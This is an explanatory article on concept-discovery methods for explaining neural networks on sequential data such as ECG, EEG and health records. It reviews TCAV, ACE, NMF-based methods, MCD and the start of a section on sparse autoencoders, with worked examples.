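# Automatic concept discovery for explaining deep models on sequential data

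## What concept discovery is and what it starts from

Concept discovery is a family of methods for explaining trained neural networks. Such a method collects the numbers that a network computes internally for many inputs, finds patterns that recur among them, and estimates how strongly each pattern affects the network's predictions. The recurring patterns are the concepts. In a network that sorts photographs a concept might be striped fur, and in a network that sorts heart recordings it might be an unusually wide spike. Nobody labels examples of the concepts beforehand. That is the difference from the older technique of concept testing, in which a person first defines a concept with examples and then checks whether the network uses it. (Many papers write "concept extraction" for concept discovery.)

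Most of these methods began with image classifiers, but many networks work on sequences such as heart and brain recordings, machine sensor readings, hospital records and text. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) gives the practical reason for explaining these networks too. Convolutional networks are prone to learning shortcuts, and a network that relies on a quirk of the data can still score well on a test set with the same quirk.

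### A network that classifies heartbeats

Suppose an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, has 250 measurements per second, and an analyst cuts it into pieces of 200 measurements, roughly one beat each. A small one-dimensional convolutional network classifies each piece as a normal beat or a premature ventricular beat. Premature ventricular beats start early, in the lower chambers of the heart, and have a wide main spike.

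The network's first layer has 32 filters, each with seven weights. Each filter slides along the recording and, at each time step, multiplies the seven measurements under it by its weights, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. This gives one number per time step and filter, or 200 × 32 numbers if zeros pad the ends of the recording. These numbers are the layer's activations for that recording. The second and third layers repeat the operation on the activations of the layer before. The network then averages each of the 32 third-layer filters' activations over time and computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these averages.

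The receptive field of a unit is the stretch of input that can influence it. Here it covers 7 measurements in the first layer, 13 in the second and 19 in the third, because each further layer adds six. Nineteen measurements last 76 milliseconds. The main spike of a premature ventricular beat usually lasts more than 120 milliseconds, so no single unit before the final averaging covers all of it. Deep networks have the opposite problem, with receptive fields too large to show where a pattern is. For InceptionTime, a well-known time-series classifier, Holzapfel and colleagues report a receptive field of 343 steps when it has ten of its building blocks, which is longer than the whole recording in this example.

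A gradient lists, for each activation in a layer, the rate at which a class score would change if that activation rose by a tiny amount and the others in the layer stayed the same. Training a network consists largely of computing gradients, so an analyst can get them afterwards with little extra computation. However, gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes, so they can be a poor guide to what happens when a pattern disappears from the input altogether.

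### What an attribution map leaves out

The commonest explanation of a single prediction is an attribution map, which assigns an importance to every time step of one input. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, review several ways to compute one for sequences. A gradient saliency map takes the slope of the class score with respect to each measurement. A class activation map suits networks that end in an average over time, as the heartbeat network does. For class $c$ and time step $t$ it is

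$$M_c(t) = \sum_k w_k^c\, A_k(t),$$

where $A_k(t)$ is the activation of filter $k$ in the last convolutional layer and $w_k^c$ is that filter's weight in the score for class $c$.

For a premature ventricular beat, the map might be high from step 90 to step 125, where the main spike is, but a cardiologist cannot tell whether the spike's width, height or steep onset raised the score. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) criticizes attribution maps in general for often marking a region without specifying what the model has identified in it. This happens partly because the backward pass adds together the contributions of many hidden units, and the sum no longer contains the separate role of each (*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, 2022).

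Each map also explains only one input. To learn how the network treats a whole class, someone has to look through many maps and judge by eye whether the highlighted stretches have something in common. People may be bad at this. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each relied on the picture itself. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. They got the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment tested two kinds of map, and only on images. A stretch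 of curve is arguably harder to recognise than a patch of a photograph, so there is little reason to expect better results on time series.

### Testing a concept that a person has defined

Kim and colleagues proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that works directly with a concept, starting from examples of it. For the heartbeat network, a cardiologist might pick out 50 recordings with a wide main spike. The analyst adds 50 random recordings and runs all 100 through the network up to a chosen layer, say the second, where each recording yields 6,400 activations. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the wide-spike examples, is the concept activation vector (CAV).

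*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) gets this direction without a linear classifier. It subtracts the average of all the activations from the average of the concept examples' activations. On image models, this was 46 times faster on average than using a classifier and gave similar vectors.

The next step measures whether the class score rises along the direction. For an input $x$, a class $k$ and a concept $C$, the directional derivative is

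$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v_C,$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of activations at the chosen layer, $h_k$ is the rest of the network from that layer to the score for class $k$, and $v_C$ is the CAV scaled to length one. A positive value means that a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which the value is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\text{number of inputs of class } k \text{ with } S_{C,k}(x) > 0}{\text{number of inputs of class } k}.$$

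Suppose the derivatives for five recordings of premature ventricular beats are 0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05 (invented values). Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so 0.05 counts as much as 0.4, and changing 0.05 to −0.01 would lower the score to 0.6.

The choice of layer affects which TCAV scores are possible. In the heartbeat network, the class score is a weighted sum of the third layer's activations, so the gradient there is the same for every recording and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The example therefore uses the second layer.

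A linear classifier will produce a direction from any two sets of examples, even random ones. If the gradients of a class's inputs all point in similar directions, their dot products with a meaningless vector will nearly all have the same sign, and the score will be close to 0 or 1 by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random examples. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected when a direction has no consistent effect, and halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests (a Bonferroni correction). Later users often add a control group of CAVs fitted on random examples alone, and keep a concept only if its scores differ from the control scores.

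The test is fairly easy to pass. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 passes, though such a small influence is hardly worth reporting. Scores also vary between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that an analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, tables, text and image-text models. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops shrinking, because derivatives close to zero keep changing sign however precise the vector becomes. Averaging over *s* independent runs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/*s*, so with a fixed supply of random examples, several modest runs give a more stable score than one large run.

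Repetition does not change the pool that the random examples come from. Schnoor and colleagues stress that the choice of this pool is rather arbitrary and can strongly affect the CAV. They built an attack that manipulates the CAV to push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. Wenkmann and Garreau also collect earlier findings that the direction for one concept changes from layer to layer, overlaps with the directions of related concepts, and depends on where in an image the concept appears. This dependence on position is a concern for sequential data, where the same spike can occur at any time step.

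### Concept testing on brain recordings and health records

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*, were the first to apply TCAV to EEG, using classifiers built on the convolutional part of BENDR, a network pre-trained on unlabelled EEG. They took some concepts from recordings in which specialists had marked events, and built others by combining a brain region with a frequency band. In a seizure classifier, two kinds of periodic epileptic discharge had high scores in nearly all of the five layers tested. In a fist-movement classifier, alpha-band activity (8 to 12 Hz) in the right motor and somatosensory cortex counted in favour of "left fist" in all five layers, which is consistent with the right side of the brain controlling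 the left hand. The primary visual cortex had no significant effect. The t-test assumes a normal distribution, which the scores clearly did not have, so the team used a rank test to compare them with the scores of random concepts. The agreement with physiology is encouraging, although the seizure classifier was middling, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.73.

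Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, criticised Madsen and colleagues' use of 60-second windows for seizure concepts, since many EEG events are short and one window can contain several kinds. They cropped each example to the event and tested a convolutional network that separates normal from abnormal EEGs with 85.1% accuracy. Spikes and periodic discharges were significant in all four layers tested, while eye movements, artefacts and background activity mostly were not. The result for spikes held on recordings from a second hospital. The patient's sex had no significant effect, but the linear classifier could barely distinguish male from female patients, so the CAV for sex meant little.

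Health records pose a different problem because a clinical concept unfolds over hours. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) studied a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one time step to the next. They defined a concept as a window of time in a patient's record and compared three ways of fitting the CAV: on the activations at the end of the window, on the activations at every step inside it, or on the difference between the activations at its end and start. CAVs fitted on every step carried over best to other time points. Kidney injury itself, included as a deliberately circular check, had a clear positive influence. Antibiotics, a stand-in for infection, had some influence, and a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys had only a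 small one. For sex, no CAV did better than shuffling the labels. Mincu and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that the network ignores sex, because a badly chosen window or too mixed a group of patients would give the same result.

In all three studies, concepts took a lot of work to prepare before any testing began. Madsen and colleagues discarded about 90% of a large archive and checked part of the remainder by hand to obtain 200 usable resting recordings. Mincu and colleagues needed clinicians to write the selection rules, then matched concept patients and control patients on age, length of stay and other traits. They see the clinicians' involvement as a strength because it keeps the concepts close to decisions a doctor can act on. But they also warn of confirmation bias, because a user can keep adjusting the examples until the expected concept appears.

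The other weakness is that a test covers only the concepts someone thought of, which more effort cannot fix. Holzapfel and colleagues note that the concepts a model uses may not match the ones people have labelled. Brenner and colleagues concede that an explanation may miss crucial factors for this reason. For example, if the heartbeat network had learned to recognise the hum of one hospital's recording machine, a cardiologist testing it with a list of spike shapes would not discover this.

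### From testing to discovery

Kim and colleagues closed their paper by suggesting research into identifying concepts automatically, and in 2019 ACE did this for image classifiers. Concept discovery reverses the order of work by starting from the activations. An algorithm finds what recurs in them, and the analyst then shows the results to an expert. The expert is still necessary, because a group of similar activations has no name and may not match anything a person would recognise. But discovery may find concepts that nobody thought to specify, such as the machine hum.

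Concept discovery in this sense is post hoc, meaning that it explains an existing network without changing it. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) separates such methods from those that introduce concepts during training, chiefly concept bottleneck models, which compute a small set of concepts from the input and then make predictions from them. The original design needed labelled concepts, but some newer ones find their own. For example, the method in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) recovered four of five predefined concepts from health records without supervision.

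*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptTime, a concept discovery method for time series. The method first trains a forecasting network to predict the next measurement and its own uncertainty, then freezes the network. It cuts the series where the forecasts fail worst, summarises how each segment behaved relative to its forecast, and clusters the summaries into 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A small classifier takes as input only how close each segment lies to each concept. On a benchmark of human movement, the method reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 42.7% when it clustered the same segments by their raw shape.

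A bottleneck is useful because its predictions have to pass through the concepts it shows, whereas a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the network it describes. But a bottleneck requires training a new model, and a hospital can't find out why its current heartbeat classifier raises false alarms by training a different one.

The method of concept discovery depends on the kind of sequence. Shickel and Rashidi define sequential data broadly, as ordered steps that each have one or more values.

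- Sampled signals have a measurement at every tick of a clock. *CENDRe* (2026), a concept-extraction method, covers cardiac, automotive, motion, robotic and semiconductor examples.
- Irregular records grow whenever something happens. Mincu and colleagues sorted hospital entries into hourly bins with 70,770 possible features, most of them empty in any given hour.
- Tokens are discrete units such as words or the letters of DNA. Some models also cut a signal into tokens. *CADENCE* (2026) works on a heart model of this sort, and scores a concept by its highest activation over the tokens of a recording, because many ECG abnormalities are brief and an average would dilute them.

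The methods differ in detail but share four steps. The analyst first chooses the pieces to compare, which for the heartbeat network could be short windows of the recording or the 32 activations at each time step. An algorithm then groups pieces with similar activations, or finds directions whose weighted sums rebuild the activations, as a sparse autoencoder does. The third step is to score how much each group or direction affects the prediction, often using gradients, as in TCAV. The last step is to check the result, for instance on synthetic recordings with patterns planted at known positions. Skipping this check is risky because clustering, like fitting a single CAV, gives a result even on noise, and an algorithm told to find ten groups will return ten.

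## Segmenting, clustering and scoring: the original procedure for images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) automated the most laborious part of TCAV, collecting examples of a concept. Its method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), cuts images of one class into segments, groups the segments that a network represents similarly, and gives each group a TCAV score.

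They thought "concept" was too hard to define precisely, so they listed three requirements instead. The first is meaningfulness, which requires that an example of a concept mean something on its own and that different people interpret it similarly. A patch of striped fur meets this requirement, unlike a single pixel. The second is coherency, which requires that a concept's examples resemble one another and differ from the examples of other concepts. The third is importance, which requires that the concept be necessary for the network to predict the class correctly.

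Meaningfulness and coherency describe how people see the examples, and only importance describes the network. A pattern that the network depends on but nobody can recognise would therefore not qualify as a concept, even though someone debugging the network would want to know about it.

### The steps and their settings

Ghorbani and colleagues tried ACE on Inception-V3, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They picked 100 classes at random and took 50 training images from each.

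ACE first divides each image using SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. SLIC runs three times on each image, producing 15, 50 and 80 patches, so that the patches range from whole objects to parts of objects to textures. Fifty images per class yield about 7,250 patches.

Inception-V3 accepts images of only one size, so each piece has to become a full image. ACE resizes the piece, ignoring its original proportions, and fills the area around it with a uniform grey, which the network receives as zero. It then runs the result through the network and records the activations of a late layer, "mixed_8". Earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects, and "mixed_8" gave the best compromise.

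ACE then sorts the pieces into 25 clusters by running k-means on their activations. This algorithm starts with 25 centres, assigns each piece to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its pieces, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. ACE keeps the 40 pieces closest to each centre as examples of the concept and discards the rest, which are more likely to be meaningless or to belong elsewhere.

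It also discards clusters that do not recur across the class. With 50 images, it keeps a cluster that has pieces from more than 25 images, more than 50 pieces from at least 13 images, or more than 100 pieces in total. These counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 pieces. The rule should keep asphalt, which appears in almost every photograph of a police van, and discard a stretch of grass that comes from a single photograph.

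Finally, ACE computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its pieces as the concept examples. This score is a looser measure than the importance requirement calls for, because the network may still perform well without a concept that has a high TCAV score.

### Tests with people

Ghorbani and colleagues tested coherency with an odd-one-out task. Thirty participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that did not belong. After four practice questions, they answered 15 questions on concepts from ACE and 15 on concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. Participants were right 99% of the time on ACE's concepts and 97% on the hand-labelled ones, compared with 17% for guessing.

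The discovered groups look about as uniform as groups that people put together. Both scores are too close to the maximum to show which is better, and ACE had already removed outliers from its clusters. The task also doesn't test whether the network uses the concepts.

In the meaningfulness test, 30 participants compared four pieces of one concept with four random pieces from the same class and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. However, four similar pieces will nearly always seem more meaningful than four unrelated ones, so this task probably measures coherency again.

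The participants also described the set they had chosen in one word, which is a harder test. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the answers were among the two most common words. For one set, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". This agreement is reasonable for everyday purposes, but a network that responds to faces is different from one that responds to people. The participants did not name the hand-labelled concepts, so there is no benchmark for how much agreement to expect.

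### Removing, adding and stitching concepts

To test the concepts' importance, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes. They cut each image into pieces as before and assigned each piece to the concept with the most similar examples. Then they removed concepts from the images, starting with the highest TCAV score. After they removed the top five, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. In the reverse test, they added concepts one by one, and the top five brought accuracy to roughly 80% of its original level.

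This shows that the top concepts cover parts of the image that the network needs, but not that ACE divided those parts up correctly. The test accounts for the number of concepts but not their size, so if five concepts cover most of a zebra, removing them removes most of the zebra, however ACE divided it.

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, repeated the removal test on ten ImageNet classes, but plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed. They also filled the removed areas with a plausible continuation of the surroundings, so that the network would not react to grey patches. Accuracy fell more slowly with ACE's concepts than with MCD's. ACE was at a disadvantage because it ranks concepts only for a whole class, while MCD ranked them for each image. Vielhaben and colleagues also note that a steep fall can mislead, because a single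 concept covering the entire object would give the steepest fall without explaining anything.

ACE also did poorly in a more recent comparison. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) compared it with three methods, one of them their own, that factorise the activations instead of clustering pieces. On ImageNet, ACE scored 0.691 for how quickly accuracy recovers as the top concepts are added back, while the other three scored between 0.908 and 0.969. It scored 0.510 for how quickly accuracy drops as the top concepts are removed, slightly better than the weakest of the three (0.484) but well below the other two (0.752 and 0.891). The comparison is rough, because both scores are defined by setting the weights in a factorisation to zero, and ACE has no such weights.

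In their last experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the network could recognise a class from its concepts without their normal arrangement. They scattered pieces of the class's four most important concepts at random over a blank image, and made 100 images per class this way. In 20 classes the network recognised more than 80% of the images, and in more than half of the classes it recognised more than 40%. Guessing would give 0.1% (the paper prints 0.001%, apparently a slip). For zebras, lionfish and king snakes, patches of skin in no particular order are often sufficient. In the remaining classes the network recognised 40% or fewer, so the arrangement probably matters more there, or ACE missed something.

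Ghorbani and colleagues linked this result to earlier findings that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. That interpretation now looks doubtful, because Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, systematically suppressed shape, texture and colour in images and found that such networks rely mostly on local shape. The stitched images fit either view, since a patch of zebra skin contains both a texture and the outlines of the stripes.

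### Discoveries and failures in use

ACE found concepts that few people would have thought to test. The most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

ACE has also exposed shortcuts in more specialised images. In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) drew a small red square in the corner of every cancer image in a set of skin-tissue slides. The trained network classified the test images perfectly, and ACE returned the red square as a significant concept for cancer. In *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024) applied ACE to a leaf-disease classifier with 95% test accuracy and found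 high scores for background colours and shadows. In the classes the network handled worst, the top concepts were mostly background. This is weaker evidence than the red square, because Amara and colleagues judged the concepts by eye and did not test whether changing the backgrounds changed the predictions.

The failures mostly come from how ACE prepares the pieces. Vielhaben and colleagues object that the segmentation ignores the network, so a piece may not match anything the network treats as a unit. SLIC cuts along boundaries of colour and brightness, which often coincide with object edges. But when the boundary is itself the feature, as with a crack, the cut removes the context that makes it recognisable.

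The second problem is that an enlarged piece on a grey background looks unlike anything in the training data. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that the choice of fill value can bias the concepts. When Sauter and colleagues used this method, their networks associated the outline of the grey area with cancer, the concepts looked random, and some TCAV scores favoured the wrong class. Training the networks on images with random grey patches fixed this. That helps someone who is still building a model, but anyone explaining an existing network would have to retrain it, and would then be explaining a different network.

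Resizing does the most harm when size helps distinguish the classes. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) tested ACE on photographs from industrial inspection in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, using three network architectures and ten random seeds on the public datasets. On metal nuts, the best ACE setting produced about ten usable concepts per run, only half of which were relevant to the class. On concrete, cracks are the only feature that separates the two classes, and the network examined in detail was 99.9% accurate. Yet most concepts showing cracks had TCAV scores near 0, which taken literally means that cracks count against the class "cracked".

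On cast metal parts, the labelled defect was a pinhole, but no ACE concept isolated it. ACE's results suggested that the network used only some yellow lines along an edge of the part. Posada-Moreno and colleagues' method, SPACE, keeps pieces at their original size and tiles them to fill the image. It found the pinholes, the yellow lines and some letters on the back of the part. The lines and letters were a shortcut, because the defective parts had come from a different mould. Posada-Moreno and colleagues were promoting their own method and judged the concepts by eye, but neither fact easily explains the near-zero scores for cracks.

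They offer a convincing explanation for such scores. ACE fits each concept activation vector by contrasting enlarged pieces with whole random images. Only the pieces have been enlarged and padded, so the vector may partly represent that difference rather than the concept. SPACE therefore cuts up and tiles the random images in the same way as the concept pieces.

Another weakness is that clusters may duplicate one another. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes them or k-means had split one concept into three. ACE also produces duplicates across classes because it treats each class separately, so snow behind a husky and snow behind a wolf count as two concepts. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) obtained 1,211 concepts from 143 classes and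 had to cluster them again to make them navigable.

Other clusters look meaningless to people. Ghorbani and colleagues call these rare and report that none reached the top five in any of their 100 classes. Huang and colleagues found that many of the concepts for "tiger cat" looked like random patches, and that ImageNet had labelled some tigers as tiger cats. A cluster that looks meaningless may therefore be a fault of ACE, a sign of bad data, or a real pattern that the network can detect but people can't, and ACE provides no way to tell which.

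### What ACE takes for granted

Holzapfel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that ACE and several of its successors had not yet been transferred to time series. They attributed this to the different dimensionality of the data and to separate channels often carrying separate information. To show the difficulty, we can check whether a sensor signal meets each of ACE's assumptions, using the heartbeat network from the previous section as the example.

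- ACE assumes a segmenter that finds objects. Signals seldom allow this, which is why methods designed for them replace the segmenter. A heartbeat has a visible main spike, but a slow drift or a change in rhythm has no edge to cut along. In a recording with several channels, a pattern may occupy one channel while the others show something unrelated. Cutting also discards position. Sauter and colleagues left out one of their planned experiments for this reason, because ACE's cropped pieces cannot show that a bias is confined to the centre of an image. A premature beat is premature only in relation to the beat before it.
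- ACE assumes that a piece can be resized and padded. For most signals this is false, because stretching a signal changes its duration and frequency. A normal main spike of 80 milliseconds takes up 20 measurements. Stretched to fill the 200 measurements that the network expects, it would last 800 milliseconds, and stretching it by just half would already give it the width of a premature ventricular beat. Padding is no safer. A flat line in an ECG can mean a loose electrode or a stopped heart, and the jump where the piece meets the line looks like a steep onset. Tiling, as in SPACE, would preserve the width but turn a single spike into a rapid rhythm.
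- ACE assumes that distance between activations matches similarity as people see it. Ghorbani and colleagues rely here on earlier research on networks trained on large image collections such as ImageNet, and they name this as the assumption that matters most. A heartbeat classifier with two classes and 32 filters per layer has had far less reason to learn such distinctions. It may put two stretches of signal close together that a cardiologist would keep apart.
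- ACE assumes a viewer who recognises a piece at sight. Signals offer this only for some experts and some patterns. Even with tissue images, Sauter and colleagues found the concepts less intuitive than those from everyday photographs. Holzapfel and colleagues used a dataset called GunPoint, which records the hand position of actors who draw and point either a prop gun or an empty hand. The telling details are a small extra lift before the arm rises and an overshoot as it comes down. On a plot these are slight bends in a curve, and they make sense only to someone who knows how the actors moved.

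## Factorising activations instead of clustering pieces

ACE puts each piece into exactly one cluster. But a stretch of ECG can contain a wide spike followed by an inverted wave, and a network may respond to both. Later methods allow for this by describing each piece as a weighted sum of concepts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that clustering and weighted sums solve the same mathematical problem under different constraints. This view is now common. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats it as well established that current methods are forms of sparse coding, which rebuilds data from a few entries of a dictionary.

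### One problem, four constraints

The analyst collects the activations in a table $A$ with one row per piece and one column per filter, and approximates it by a product:

$$A \approx UV.$$

Each row of $V$ is a concept, written as a list of activations. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one piece. The method chooses both tables to make the total squared error as small as possible:

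$$\|A-UV\|^2 = \sum_i \Big\| a_i - \sum_j u_{ij}\, v_j \Big\|^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the row for piece $i$, $v_j$ is concept $j$ and $u_{ij}$ is the amount of concept $j$ in piece $i$. Without further constraints the problem has endlessly many equally good solutions, because mixing the concepts and unmixing the amounts to match leaves the product unchanged. The constraint therefore largely determines which concepts come out.

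- K-means allows one 1 in each row of $U$ and zeros elsewhere. The error is then the squared distance between each piece and its single concept, the centre of its cluster.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be at right angles to one another. After subtracting the average activation, it picks the directions along which the pieces vary most. No other set of the same number of directions gives a smaller error.
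- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both tables, so concepts can add to one another but never cancel. The usual algorithm holds one table fixed while it solves for the other, then swaps, until the error stops falling.
- A sparse autoencoder computes $U$ from $A$ with a small network and allows only a few non-zero entries per row. It can have more concepts than the layer has filters.

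A small example (with invented values) shows how much the constraint matters. Filters 1 and 2 respond to a wide spike, and filter 3 to an inverted wave after it. The first piece has only the spike, the second has both patterns, and the third has only the wave:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\2&2&2\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the analyst asks for two concepts. K-means must then group two of the pieces. Grouping the first two gives the average (2, 2, 1), which differs from each by 1 on filter 3, for a total squared error of 2. Grouping the last two would give an error of 4, and grouping the first and third an error of 6, so k-means returns (2, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 2). The first is a wide spike with half an inverted wave, which none of the pieces contains.

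NMF rebuilds the table exactly:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

NMF's concepts are the spike and the wave, and the second piece contains both. PCA also has no error with two concepts, but its main concept is roughly (0.63, 0.63, −0.46), a contrast between having the spike and having the wave. NMF's concepts are at right angles, like PCA's, but PCA does not return them because the pieces vary more along the contrast.

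Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and NMF on three image networks, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. On ResNet50, one of these networks, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. NMF set 44% of the amounts to zero, while PCA set none and so described every image with every concept. PCA can also miss a concept that is present in every example, such as the head in pictures of dogs, because the concept doesn't vary. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise, which seems reasonable. However, all three errors are large, so the concepts leave out much of the layer's activity whichever method finds them.

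### ICE and CRAFT

*Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal et al., 2020) replaced ACE's clustering with NMF. Its method, Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE), makes a row of $A$ for every position in every image. For the heartbeat network, a row would hold the 32 activations at one time step. The analyst would not have to cut, stretch or pad the recording, and a column of $U$, read in time order, would show where a concept is present.

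The method is invertible because $UV$ is again a table of activations, which the analyst can feed into the rest of the network. If the predictions barely change, the concepts have kept the information those predictions depend on. Fel, Boutin and colleagues cite human tests of ICE as evidence that people can interpret the concepts NMF finds.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) kept NMF but returned to cutting images into pieces. It starts from all the images the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies. It takes random rectangular crops and enlarges them to full size, which avoids ACE's grey padding and produces inputs like the crops many modern image networks see during training. It averages each filter's activations over each crop to get one row per crop, then factorises the table. For a new image, it keeps the concepts fixed and solves for the non-negative amounts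 of each that best rebuild the image's activations.

In one of their examples, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when shovelling snow. An attribution map could not have shown that the network treated the spacesuit as ski pants.

CRAFT's recursive step splits merged concepts. Late layers give images of the same class similar activations, so a concept found there may blend several patterns. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the unclear concept is strongest, records their activations at an earlier layer, and factorises these into sub-concepts.

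Fel, Picard and colleagues tested this with an odd-one-out task. Among 37 laypeople, accuracy rose from 61% for concepts to 67% for sub-concepts. Among 36 experts, it rose from 70% to 75%, but that difference was not statistically significant. When participants chose whether a crop fitted better with its sub-concept or its parent concept, about 75% chose the sub-concept. That result is less informative because a narrower group will nearly always look like a better match for one of its own members.

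CRAFT was also compared with ACE on how well their explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. A score of 1 means that people did no better than those who had seen no explanations. To make the comparison fair, one version of CRAFT showed only the concepts, without maps of where they appear.

| Task | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | Full CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
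| Leaves | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

CRAFT beat ACE every time, but on the foxes both made people worse at predicting the network's output. Concepts alone were little better than a good attribution map, which scored 1.34 on the huskies and 1.13 on the leaves. Much of full CRAFT's advantage on the huskies came from combining concepts with maps.

Fel, Picard and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This is hard to reconcile with how ICE builds its table, since each row lists filter activations without their position. For signals, ICE's rows are safer than enlarged crops, because enlarging a crop changes a pattern's duration, as ACE's resizing does.

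### A concept with more than one direction

Under all four constraints, a concept is a single direction or point. In multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), Vielhaben and colleagues let a concept be a subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of several directions. Wide spikes, for example, may vary in height and steepness in ways that a single direction can't describe.

Like ICE, MCD treats each position as a row. It tries to write each row as a weighted sum of as few other rows as possible. The rows in each sum tend to come from the same subspace as the row being written, so the algorithm groups rows by these links instead of by distance. It then runs PCA inside each group to find the subspace's directions.

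The last hidden layer offers an extra check. In the heartbeat network, a class score is a weighted sum of the 32 averaged activations plus a constant. MCD divides these activations into one part for each concept and a remainder outside all of them. Multiplying each part by the class weights gives contributions that add up exactly to the score, apart from the constant. The share of the class weights that the concepts cover is the completeness score,

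$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w_\perp|^2}{|w|^2},$$

where $w$ is the list of class weights and $w_\perp$ is the part of it outside every concept.

On ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7. Counting concepts favours MCD, because each of its concepts had 44 directions on average, or about 210 across all the concepts it needed. A person has fewer concepts to look at with MCD, but each one is more complicated.

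The removal test, in which MCD beat ACE, also showed a problem with orthogonality. After Vielhaben and colleagues removed PCA's most important concept from an image, removing more concepts had almost no further effect on accuracy. PCA had put nearly everything relevant into one broad concept and left the others almost empty. Forcing MCD's subspaces to be orthogonal had the same effect. Parts of the same animal tend to appear together, so there is no reason to expect a network to represent them at right angles. The same is probably true of a spike and the wave that follows it.

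### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to copy activations through a layer in which only a few units may be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the basic version, which consists of an encoder and a decoder:

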